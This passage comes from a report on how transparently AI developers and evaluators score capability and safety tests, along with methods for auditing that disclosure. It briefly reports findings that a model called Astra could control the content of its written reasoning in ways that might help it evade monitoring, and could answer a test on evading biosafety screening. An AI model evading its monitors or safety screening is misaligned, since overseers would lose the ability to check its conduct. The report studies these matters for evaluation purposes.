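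Anthropic's other negative conclusion is about AI research. It found that Opus 5.5 was far from able to replace its research scientists and engineers, and that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI. An outsider could not apply what looks like a fixed threshold from the executive summary alone, because it does not explain how Anthropic measures pace, how long an increase must last to count as sustained, or how the company separates AI's contribution from that of its staff.

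It is especially difficult to determine how much AI contributes to progress. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic estimated that the model increased productivity about fourfold, but did not treat this as a fourfold acceleration of progress. Anthropic had traced some gains to advances made by people, and its investigations had not supported early claims of large AI contributions.

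A fourfold gain could still leave progress below the threshold. Suppose AI makes 60% of research work four times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The work then takes 0.40 + 0.60/4 = 0.55 of the original time, so the pace rises by a factor of 1.8. If AI speeds up 70% of the work, the factor is 2.1. People who agree about the fourfold gain could therefore disagree about whether a model crosses the threshold because they estimate that share differently.

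### METR's review of a staff survey

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated, so it based this conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the argument using unpublished material, including the survey questions, summaries of follow-up conversations and an internal review of the report.

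The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would both have chosen "unlikely", so even if every employee chose it, the result would not show that the risk was very low.

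The result was also not unanimous at first, because five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR thought it would have been accurate to report that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and that one gave no direct answer. It expected Anthropic to correct the statement.

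METR found no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it saw, but warned that people may feel pushed towards low-risk answers when an employer questions only those who gave high-risk ones. The survey's framing may have had the same effect, since one table of questions was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%. It also doubted that employees can accurately judge AI's effect on their work, given its own experiments on software developers' productivity.

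METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated an important field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had been limited to the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

### Claude as a grader of Anthropic's research

Anthropic published a different kind of evidence on September 17, when it introduced its R&D Automation Index. The index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models perform. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, at which AI works without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the two levels that matter most here:

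- At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

Anthropic placed 26% of its AI research work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic's own models rated Slack messages and other work records to produce the evidence. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-produced work.

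The headline figure depends heavily on where the grader sets the boundary between close direction and supervision. If 26% of the work is at AL4 and more than 90% is at AL3 or above, at least 64% must be at AL3. A more lenient grader that moved a tenth of the AL3 work up a level would raise the headline figure from 26% to about 32%.

The direction of any bias is hard to guess. Claude might overstate the role of AI because work records describe what an agent did in more detail than what a person thought. It might understate that role if employees take credit in their messages for work that an agent did. Besides the usual details about an automated grader, an outsider would need the rule for weighting large and small tasks, and evidence that Anthropic rated February and August the same way.

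The index measures who does the work, whereas the threshold concerns how fast development moves. AI could lead a quarter of the work without doubling the pace, so the index is consistent with the conclusion about Opus 5.5 that Anthropic published five days later. This difference shows why one measure of automation isn't enough. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader set that includes the share of research spending that goes to capital, and effects on AI progress and human oversight.

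### What outside evaluators could check

Most of the outside work on these decisions tested models rather than reviewing developers' conclusions. UK AISI gave Astra four tests related to monitoring. It found that Astra followed instructions about what to put in its written reasoning on 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI concluded that Astra had capabilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it did so and made no claim about how well people can monitor Astra overall. UK AISI also had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent.

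In SecureBio's tests of biological capabilities, Astra achieved the highest scores SecureBio had seen on two versions of its virology test, but did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test about human pathogens. In a test of evading safety screening, Astra produced the first response to earn full credit on both grading criteria, though SecureBio's experts were unsure that it would work in practice. Of these results, OpenAI's indicative thresholds cover only those on virology troubleshooting, and OpenAI does not explain in its card how much weight it gave the others.

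Anthropic states that external testing of Opus 5.5 was consistent with its own conclusion about AI research. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the outside evaluators, but neither the announcement nor the card's executive summary links them to particular findings. "Consistent with" could mean that the evaluators tried hard to disprove the conclusion and failed, or that they ran a few tests that did not contradict it.

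METR's review of the February report compared the published summaries with unpublished evidence and found them generally consistent. This kind of check makes an attestation useful. The review was limited, however, because Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto publication, although it did neither. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

Anthropic plans to embed people from several outside organisations and let them see internal processes, systems and data much as its employees do, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. These evaluators could learn when the company set a threshold and who disagreed with a conclusion, which they could not learn by testing a finished model. How much the public learns would depend on what the evaluators were free to publish.

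### Secrecy and disagreement

METR rated Anthropic's claims separately for the adequacy of the information, the rigour of the analysis and METR's own agreement with them. Separate ratings matter because more disclosure can supply missing information but may not settle a disagreement about how to interpret the evidence.

Some gaps would be easy to fill. OpenAI concluded that Astra was below the High level for AI self-improvement partly because its 78% score on a test of finding faults in research experiments was "below our indicative threshold". The text does not give the threshold, so a reader cannot tell how far below it Astra scored. OpenAI also does not report how far its 14 biology experts disagreed. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says outsiders' knowledge of automated AI research depends almost wholly on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

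Other disagreements would remain even with full disclosure. Anthropic and METR, for example, differ over which capability matters. Anthropic's February report treated the absence of full automation as enough to consider the risk low. METR replied that progress could still speed up dangerously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on that model's card, thezvi complains that Anthropic's autonomy tests are saturated and the company is "going on vibes". Publishing more scores from those tests would not help, because the tests no longer distinguish a model that could replace a researcher from one that could not. Anthropic would need harder tests, or other evidence such as the measures of algorithmic efficiency and research spending that METR recommended.

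## How to measure the transparency of scoring

Audits so far have covered either a few model reports in depth or many research papers in little detail, so it is still unclear how often developers omit a given scoring detail when they report their own capability and safety tests. Finding out requires meta-research, the study of how research is conducted and reported. Several recent audits, mostly on subjects other than scoring, show how much an auditor's choices can change the answer.

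### The sampling frame and the unit

A sampling frame is the list from which an auditor draws documents. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) built an unusually large one to measure how far the models tested in research papers lagged behind the best available. They searched OpenAlex, a public index of research, for terms such as "LLM" and "ChatGPT". The search returned 112,303 candidates, and an AI model judged that 18,574 of them evaluated a language model.

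Even a frame of this size can miss many relevant papers. The first search stopped at 76,940 records because of a limit in the index's software, and a second search found the remaining 35,363. Gringras and Salahshoor then drew 9,379 records on related topics that their search terms had not matched, and found that 336 of these (3.6%) were also evaluations. They concluded that the search had found only about 60% of the relevant papers on those topics.

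The choice of which papers to sample can also change a disclosure rate. Of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full, 18.4% gave the date of the evaluation, and the rate among medical papers was 28%. They cite an earlier audit of medical papers in leading journals, which found a rate of 50.9%. The two audits cover different periods, but an auditor who read only leading journals would probably overestimate how often papers disclose the date.

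The auditor must also choose whether to assess reports, tests or single scores. Tests suit most questions about scoring, because a report can document some of its tests better than others. Reports are better for questions about risk conclusions, which usually draw on several tests. Assessing single scores is useful when an evaluator reports the same test under two scoring rules, but otherwise it counts the same documentation repeatedly. If one report has 40 tests and nine others have four each, the first supplies more than half of the tests. An auditor can prevent this by capping the number of tests sampled from each report.

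### Disclosure items and the denominator

Each disclosure item should belong to one stage of scoring, so that the results show which stages have gaps. The list below is a short version that an auditor could apply to any test.

| Stage | Disclosure item | Not applicable when |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | What the test is meant to measure | Never |
| Items | How many the system answered, and how the evaluator chose them | Never |
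| Elicitation | Model version, prompts, tools and number of attempts | Never |
| Answer key or rubric | Who wrote it and who checked it | Never |
| Grader | A person's qualifications, an AI model's version and instructions, or a program's matching rule | Never |
| Grader | Agreement between graders, or with experts | A program does all the grading |
| Scoring rule | How repeated attempts combine | The system has one attempt per item |
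| Scoring rule | Number and treatment of refusals, invalid outputs and errors | Never |
| Uncertainty | An interval, or the spread over repeated runs | Never |
| Threshold | Its value, and when the evaluator set it | The evaluator uses no threshold |
| Risk conclusion | The reasons, and a result that would have changed it | The evaluator draws no conclusion about risk |

An auditor can score these items as Moghadasi and Ghaderi did, giving half a point for a partial detail and leaving inapplicable items out of the denominator. Suppose a test allows one attempt per task and has no threshold, so only nine of the 11 items apply. If four are present, two partial and three absent, the test scores 5 out of 9, or 56%. Counting the two inapplicable items as absent would lower the score to 5 out of 11, or 45%.

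Auditors can find it hard to decide whether to code a field as absent or not applicable. Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave the SWE-bench paper 0 in the field for whether a paper describes the software around an agent. The paper tests models directly and uses no such software, so they accept that another auditor could reasonably have coded the field as not applicable. That change would have raised the paper's overall score from 0.20 to 0.25.

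A report may also omit the information needed to decide whether an item applies. For example, if it doesn't identify who or what graded the answers, the auditor can't tell whether agreement with experts is relevant. Dropping the item would reward the evaluator for disclosing less. It is better to code the item as absent, or to code it as "cannot tell" and calculate the rate twice, once counting such items as absent and once excluding them.

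The choice of denominator and criteria can change a headline figure substantially. Gringras and Salahshoor found 790 papers that combined three faults: a model well behind the best available, weak or undocumented elicitation, and a conclusion about AI in general with no human comparison. They report this as 8.9% of 8,921 papers. The same 790 are 10.6% of the 7,435 papers for which every part could be decided, and 4.4% of a wider set of 17,915. When they counted either the general conclusion or the missing human comparison as enough for the third fault, the rate rose to 36.8%.

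### Registering the plan

Auditors can choose a denominator after seeing which one gives the more striking result. Preregistration guards against this by having the auditor deposit a dated plan with the sampling frame, items, coding rules and main comparisons before looking at the data. The auditor can also list in the plan results that would count against their expectations. Gringras and Salahshoor expected that few papers would disclose whether a model's reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering, was on. They registered that a disclosure rate of 50% or more in abstracts would refute this expectation, and they found a rate of 2.2%.

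A registered plan also exposes mistakes. Gringras and Salahshoor had promised to halt if agreement between two people on each paper's main model fell below a kappa of 0.80. Kappa was 0.681, but the check they ran compared only whether each person had named a model at all. That gave 0.896, and they continued. They later disclosed the error and replaced the human choice with a mechanical rule, but did not repeat the two-person check. The median lag is between 10.45 and 14.01 points on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, depending on which of a paper's models counts as the main one, so the error affects the size of the lag but not whether there is one.

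They list other departures from their original plan, including using a different AI coder, partly because of its cost, and not reporting several planned analyses. Readers can judge each change because the plan is public.

### Blind double coding and Cohen's kappa

Two people should code at least a sample of the tests separately, without seeing each other's codes or those of an AI model. For example, they could each check the same 100 tests to see whether the grader's version is reported.

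| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| First coder: no | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 85 tests, a rate of 0.85. Some of that agreement would occur even if each coder assigned codes at random at their usual rates. The first says yes to 25% of tests and the second to 30%, so chance alone would give 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.60. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the coders achieve:

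kappa = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625.

Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high if a detail is rarely disclosed. If both coders said yes to only 2 tests and no to 83, with the same 15 disagreements, raw agreement would still be 0.85, but chance agreement would be about 0.83 and kappa about 0.13. The auditor should therefore publish all four counts for each item. For codes with a natural order, such as absent, partial and present, a weighted kappa gives less weight to disagreements between neighbouring codes than to those between the extremes.

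High agreement between coders does not show that their codes are right. If the codebook accepts the phrase "expert graders" as a statement of qualifications, both coders will accept it. The results also depend on how disagreements are settled. Gringras and Salahshoor had planned to use an independent third reviewer, but instead had an AI model apply the rules under the direction of one of the two coders. They estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about AI as a whole when the paper tested particular models. The estimate would be 50.2% using the first coder's codes alone and 58.6% using the second's.

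### Machine coding and its errors

An AI model can code thousands of documents, but its errors change the resulting disclosure rates. Comparing its codes with a human-coded sample gives its sensitivity (the share of real disclosures it finds) and its specificity (the share of missing disclosures it correctly marks as missing).

The observed rate combines real disclosures that the model found with absent ones that it marked as present:

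observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the model marks 30% of tests as disclosing a detail, with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.85, the corrected rate is 0.15 / 0.75, or 20%. In a set of 1,000 tests, the model would correctly mark 180 of the 200 tests that disclose the detail and wrongly mark 120 of the 800 that don't, for a total of 300, or 30%.

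The accuracy of the correction depends on the human-coded sample. If that sample has 200 tests without the disclosure, the 95% range for a specificity of 0.85 is roughly 0.80 to 0.90. The corrected rate then ranges from 14% to 25%, before allowing for error in the other figures. The formula also doesn't correct individual codes, so an auditor can use it to estimate a rate for the industry but not to accuse a particular developer.

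Gringras and Salahshoor's estimate of 52.5% comes from a correction of this kind. Their AI coder, DeepSeek's V4 Flash, marked about 42% of abstracts as drawing a conclusion about AI as a whole. Its sensitivity was about 0.75 and its specificity about 0.95, so the formula gives a corrected figure of 53%. They used a related Bayesian method, which gave an interval of 47.3% to 57.9%.

Error rates may differ between kinds of document. Only two of the human-coded papers fell outside the five main fields, and without the correction for that group the estimate falls to 48.5%. Errors that change over time would be worse, because they could create a false trend. Gringras and Salahshoor checked for this and found almost the same sensitivity and specificity for papers up to 2024 as for later ones. However, people coded only papers that the machine had already classified as evaluations, so the check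 can't show how many evaluations the machine missed.

### The auditor's own graders

Auditors sometimes have several AI models code each document and use the majority label. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored the documentation of 50 AI models this way for less than $3. For each subject, a search service collected public material, and three AI raters labelled the subject "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent".

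Majority voting reduces errors that raters make independently. On a yes-or-no question, three such raters who are each right 85% of the time would reach the right answer about 94% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, accuracy stays at 85%. The raters in this audit also read the same search results, so a vote could not recover a document that the search had missed. With three labels, the raters could also split three ways, and the paper gives no rule for that case.

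An audit of scoring is itself an evaluation with graders, so the auditor owes readers the same details that the audit looks for.

| Audit | AI coder | Check against people | Repeated coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gringras and Salahshoor | DeepSeek V4 Flash, with a published prompt | Two coders; 231 papers used for the correction | Same code for the abstract's conclusion in 88.7% of 151 papers |
| Xu and colleagues | Gemma 4 31B | Two annotators; 230 codings, with 76% exact agreement after weighting | Same score on every completed repeat of those 230 |
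| Mamirov and colleagues | Three unnamed models | None reported | None reported |

The second row describes *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026), an audit of how developers document the ethical sourcing of models that write code. Its coder had to quote a passage for every positive answer, and software confirmed that all 2,589 quotations appeared in the source text. This check can detect invented quotations but not evidence that the coder missed. Anand also validated machine coding against a person who coded blind.

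Readers cannot check even the list of disclosure items in Mamirov and colleagues' paper, because the text gives 23 subsections and the table of weights lists 36. Gringras and Salahshoor disclose far more, but they share the log of how they settled disagreements only on request, although they had planned to deposit it publicly.

### Where to look for a missing detail

Because details can be spread over several documents, an audit's result depends on where the auditor looks. Xu and colleagues measured this effect for 26 models and 20 subjects, such as licensing, energy use and workers' pay. They scored each subject from 0 (no evidence) to 5 (evidence an outsider could verify).

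When the audit used only the model cards, 55% of the model–subject pairs had no evidence. When it also used the documents that the cards referenced directly, that share fell to 34% and the mean score rose from 1.77 to 2.82. Most of the increase came from the developers' own documents listed in the cards' metadata, which alone raised the mean to 2.58. The audit did not cover rubrics or graders, but an audit of scoring that checked only the model report could overstate omissions in the same way.

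Following references can also lead to crediting the wrong model. The StarCoder2-15B card links to a paper that reports carbon emissions for two smaller versions and says the 15B figures will come later, but the 15B model still received full marks for emissions. Two Qwen model cards linked to repositories that now describe newer models. When Xu and colleagues removed errors like these, the overall averages hardly changed, but the errors would have misled a reader interested in one model.

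The equivalent error in scoring would be to credit a test with a rubric written for an earlier version of the benchmark. An auditor should therefore record which model and test version each document covers. It also helps to report one rate for the main document alone, to show what a reader learns from the report, and another for everything it links to, to show what a determined reader could find.

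### Asking developers and authors

Auditors can give evaluators a right to reply, as Reed and colleagues did with three companies, so that evaluators can correct an audit before publication. The auditor should ask for public passages that the coders missed, and change a code only if the passage was public on the date collection ended. If new private information also counted, companies that replied would look more transparent than equally open companies that did not.

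Results that depend on private information are still valuable if reported separately. The best-known precedent is ReproHum, a project that studies whether researchers can repeat human evaluations of language software. In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (2023), Anya Belz and colleagues estimated that outsiders could repeat only about 5% of such evaluations from public information, and about 20% with help from the original researchers. Those evaluations predate most of today's automated graders, so the rates may not describe current practice, but the same comparison can be made for newer evaluations.

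In related work the same year, members of the project found flaws in all but one of the experiments they had chosen to repeat. Asking for missing details can therefore reveal flaws in a test as well as gaps in its description.

Replies to the auditor's messages can show whether a missing detail is secret, public elsewhere or unrecorded, or whether the check was never done. If no one replies, any of these could be true, so the auditor should report non-replies separately.

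### Re-grading from the published description

Coding an evaluation's documents can show that its rubric is public, but not that the rubric is clear enough to use. A re-grading test checks that clarity directly. The auditor gives new graders a sample of the system's original outputs and only the public description of the grading, then compares their grades with the original ones.

Graders are inconsistent, so some disagreement would occur even with perfect documentation. A second group should therefore grade the same outputs with the full internal instructions. If this group matches 92% of the original grades and the group with only public information matches 80%, the gap of 12 percentage points estimates how much the missing instructions matter. Without the second group, the auditor might attribute all 20 points of disagreement to the documentation.

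The test requires qualified graders and access to outputs, which developers may not publish. Graders would also need clearance to see dangerous biological material.

An auditor with confidential access can compare the public report with internal material, as METR did with Anthropic's staff survey. The auditor can then tell which omissions are harmless and which would change a reader's conclusion. But this method covers only developers that agree to it, and they may be the ones with the least to hide.

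### Repeating the audit, and whether checklists work

A single audit cannot show whether transparency is improving. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat theirs in the second quarter of 2028 under the same protocol. An auditor who changes the disclosure items between rounds needs to recode the old documents under the new list. Otherwise, the change in the disclosure rate could come from the new list alone.

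Trends also depend on which documents are searched. Xu and colleagues compared successive releases within model families and looked for changes of at least three points on a subject. They found 14 declines and 7 improvements from model cards alone, but 7 declines and 16 improvements when they included the linked documents.

If disclosure rises after a new standard is introduced, the standard may not be the cause. Researchers have tested this in medicine with CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised trials introduced in 1996. A 2012 Cochrane review by Lucy Turner and colleagues examined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Reporting was better in journals that endorsed CONSORT on 25 of 27 measures, though only five of the differences were statistically significant. The largest difference was that reports in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to adequately explain how researchers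 hid upcoming treatment assignments from those enrolling patients.

Journals were not randomly assigned to endorse the checklist, and few of the evaluations adjusted for other differences between them. Better-run journals may have been more likely both to endorse the checklist and to publish complete reports. The result makes it plausible that a checklist improves reporting of AI evaluations, but does not show that it improves the evaluations themselves. A stronger test would be to randomly assign some evaluators to complete a checklist and compare their reports with those of the rest.

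### What each method can and cannot show

| Method | Can show | Cannot show | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human coding | How often documents give a detail | Whether the detail is true, or why it is missing | Hours of expert reading |
| Machine coding with correction | Rates over thousands of documents | A dependable verdict on one document | A large human-coded sample |
| Following references | Whether a detail is public outside the main report | Whether ordinary readers would find it | Matching documents to model and test versions |
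| Right to reply | Passages that the coders missed | Whether private assurances are true | Delay, and pressure from the organisations under audit |
| Author queries | Whether a missing detail exists | Why someone did not answer | Weeks of correspondence |
| Re-grading | Whether outsiders can apply the published method | Whether the method is valid | Access to outputs and qualified graders |
| Public–confidential comparison | What the developer withheld and whether it matters | Anything about developers that refuse | Negotiated access, often with limits on publication |
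| Repeated audit | Whether disclosure changes | What caused the change | Recoding old documents |

### One score or several

A single score makes papers easy to compare but can hide the details a reader most needs. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit, the papers on GSM8K, a mathematics test, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, both score 0.50. The GSM8K paper partly discloses costs but gives no breakdown of failures, while the MMLU paper gives a partial breakdown but no costs. Moghadasi and Ghaderi print the separate fields beside the total so that readers can see the difference.

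Choosing the weights is another judgement, and it can change which developer scores higher. Suppose one developer discloses 90% of the details about items and elicitation but 30% of those about grading, and a second discloses 60% of each. With equal weights, both score 60%. If grading counts for two-thirds of the total, the first developer's score falls to 50%, and if it counts for one-third, it rises to 70%, while the second stays at 60%. Mamirov and colleagues designed their weights to favour safety, but their scheme gives 4% of the total for describing a model's architecture and 1% for reporting red-team results.

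An all-or-nothing score prevents easy items from compensating for important ones, but it hides progress because a paper that omits one detail counts the same as one that omits them all. Gringras and Salahshoor found that 1.18% of papers disclosed every applicable detail of how they had configured the model, while the rates for individual details ranged from 5.6% to 71.9%. A summary figure can still be useful for tracking one fixed list over time, but for most other purposes a separate rate for each stage is more informative.

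### A model study

The following design combines the methods to measure how fully developers and outside evaluators document how they score capability and safety tests. The numbers are illustrative.

1. **Build the frame.** List every model report and outside evaluation report from one calendar year, including those with little detail. Suppose there are 60.
2. **Sample the tests.** List the tests in each report and draw up to five at random, from both capability and safety tests where possible. This gives at most 300 tests.
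3. **Write and register the rules.** Try the 11 disclosure items on ten tests outside the sample, revise the codebook, then register it with the planned denominators, the lowest acceptable kappa and the action to take if an item falls below it.
4. **Save the documents.** On one date, copy each report and everything it links to directly, and note which model and test version each document covers.
5. **Code the tests.** Two people code 100 tests separately and divide the other 200 between them. They code each test from the report alone, then with the linked documents, and save a quotation for every detail they find.
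6. **Use an AI model as an extra reader.** It codes all 300 tests, and people reread the passages where it disagrees with them.
7. **Invite replies.** Send each organisation its codes and quotations and allow four weeks. Ask separately for missed public passages and for missing details that the organisation is willing to share.
8. **Test the descriptions.** Have outsiders re-grade outputs from 20 of the tests, and compare public and confidential versions for any developer that agrees.
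9. **Publish the results.** Give the rates by stage, all denominators, the agreement counts, departures from the plan, the coders' identities and interests, and the individual codes.
10. **Repeat it the next year.** Recode 30 of the old tests as well, to check whether the coders have become stricter or more lenient.

People do most of the coding here because correcting for an AI model's coding errors would be too imprecise with a sample of this size. If only 20 of the double-coded tests disclose a detail and the model finds 18 of them, its sensitivity is 0.90, but the 95% interval runs from 0.70 to 0.97. Correction makes more sense when the frame contains thousands of papers and the auditor can obtain several hundred human codings. At an hour per test, the human coding would take about 400 hours. It could take longer, since Moghadasi and Ghaderi allowed roughly an hour per paper for only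 five fields.

The results would also be less precise than those from 300 unrelated tests, because tests in the same report tend to share the same gaps. For a disclosure rate near 50%, 300 unrelated tests would give a margin of about 6 percentage points either way. If the correlation between tests in the same report is 0.5, five tests from one report give as much information as 1.67 unrelated tests, so the whole sample is equivalent to about 100 unrelated tests and the margin is about 10 points. Adding reports would narrow the margin much more than adding tests from the same reports.
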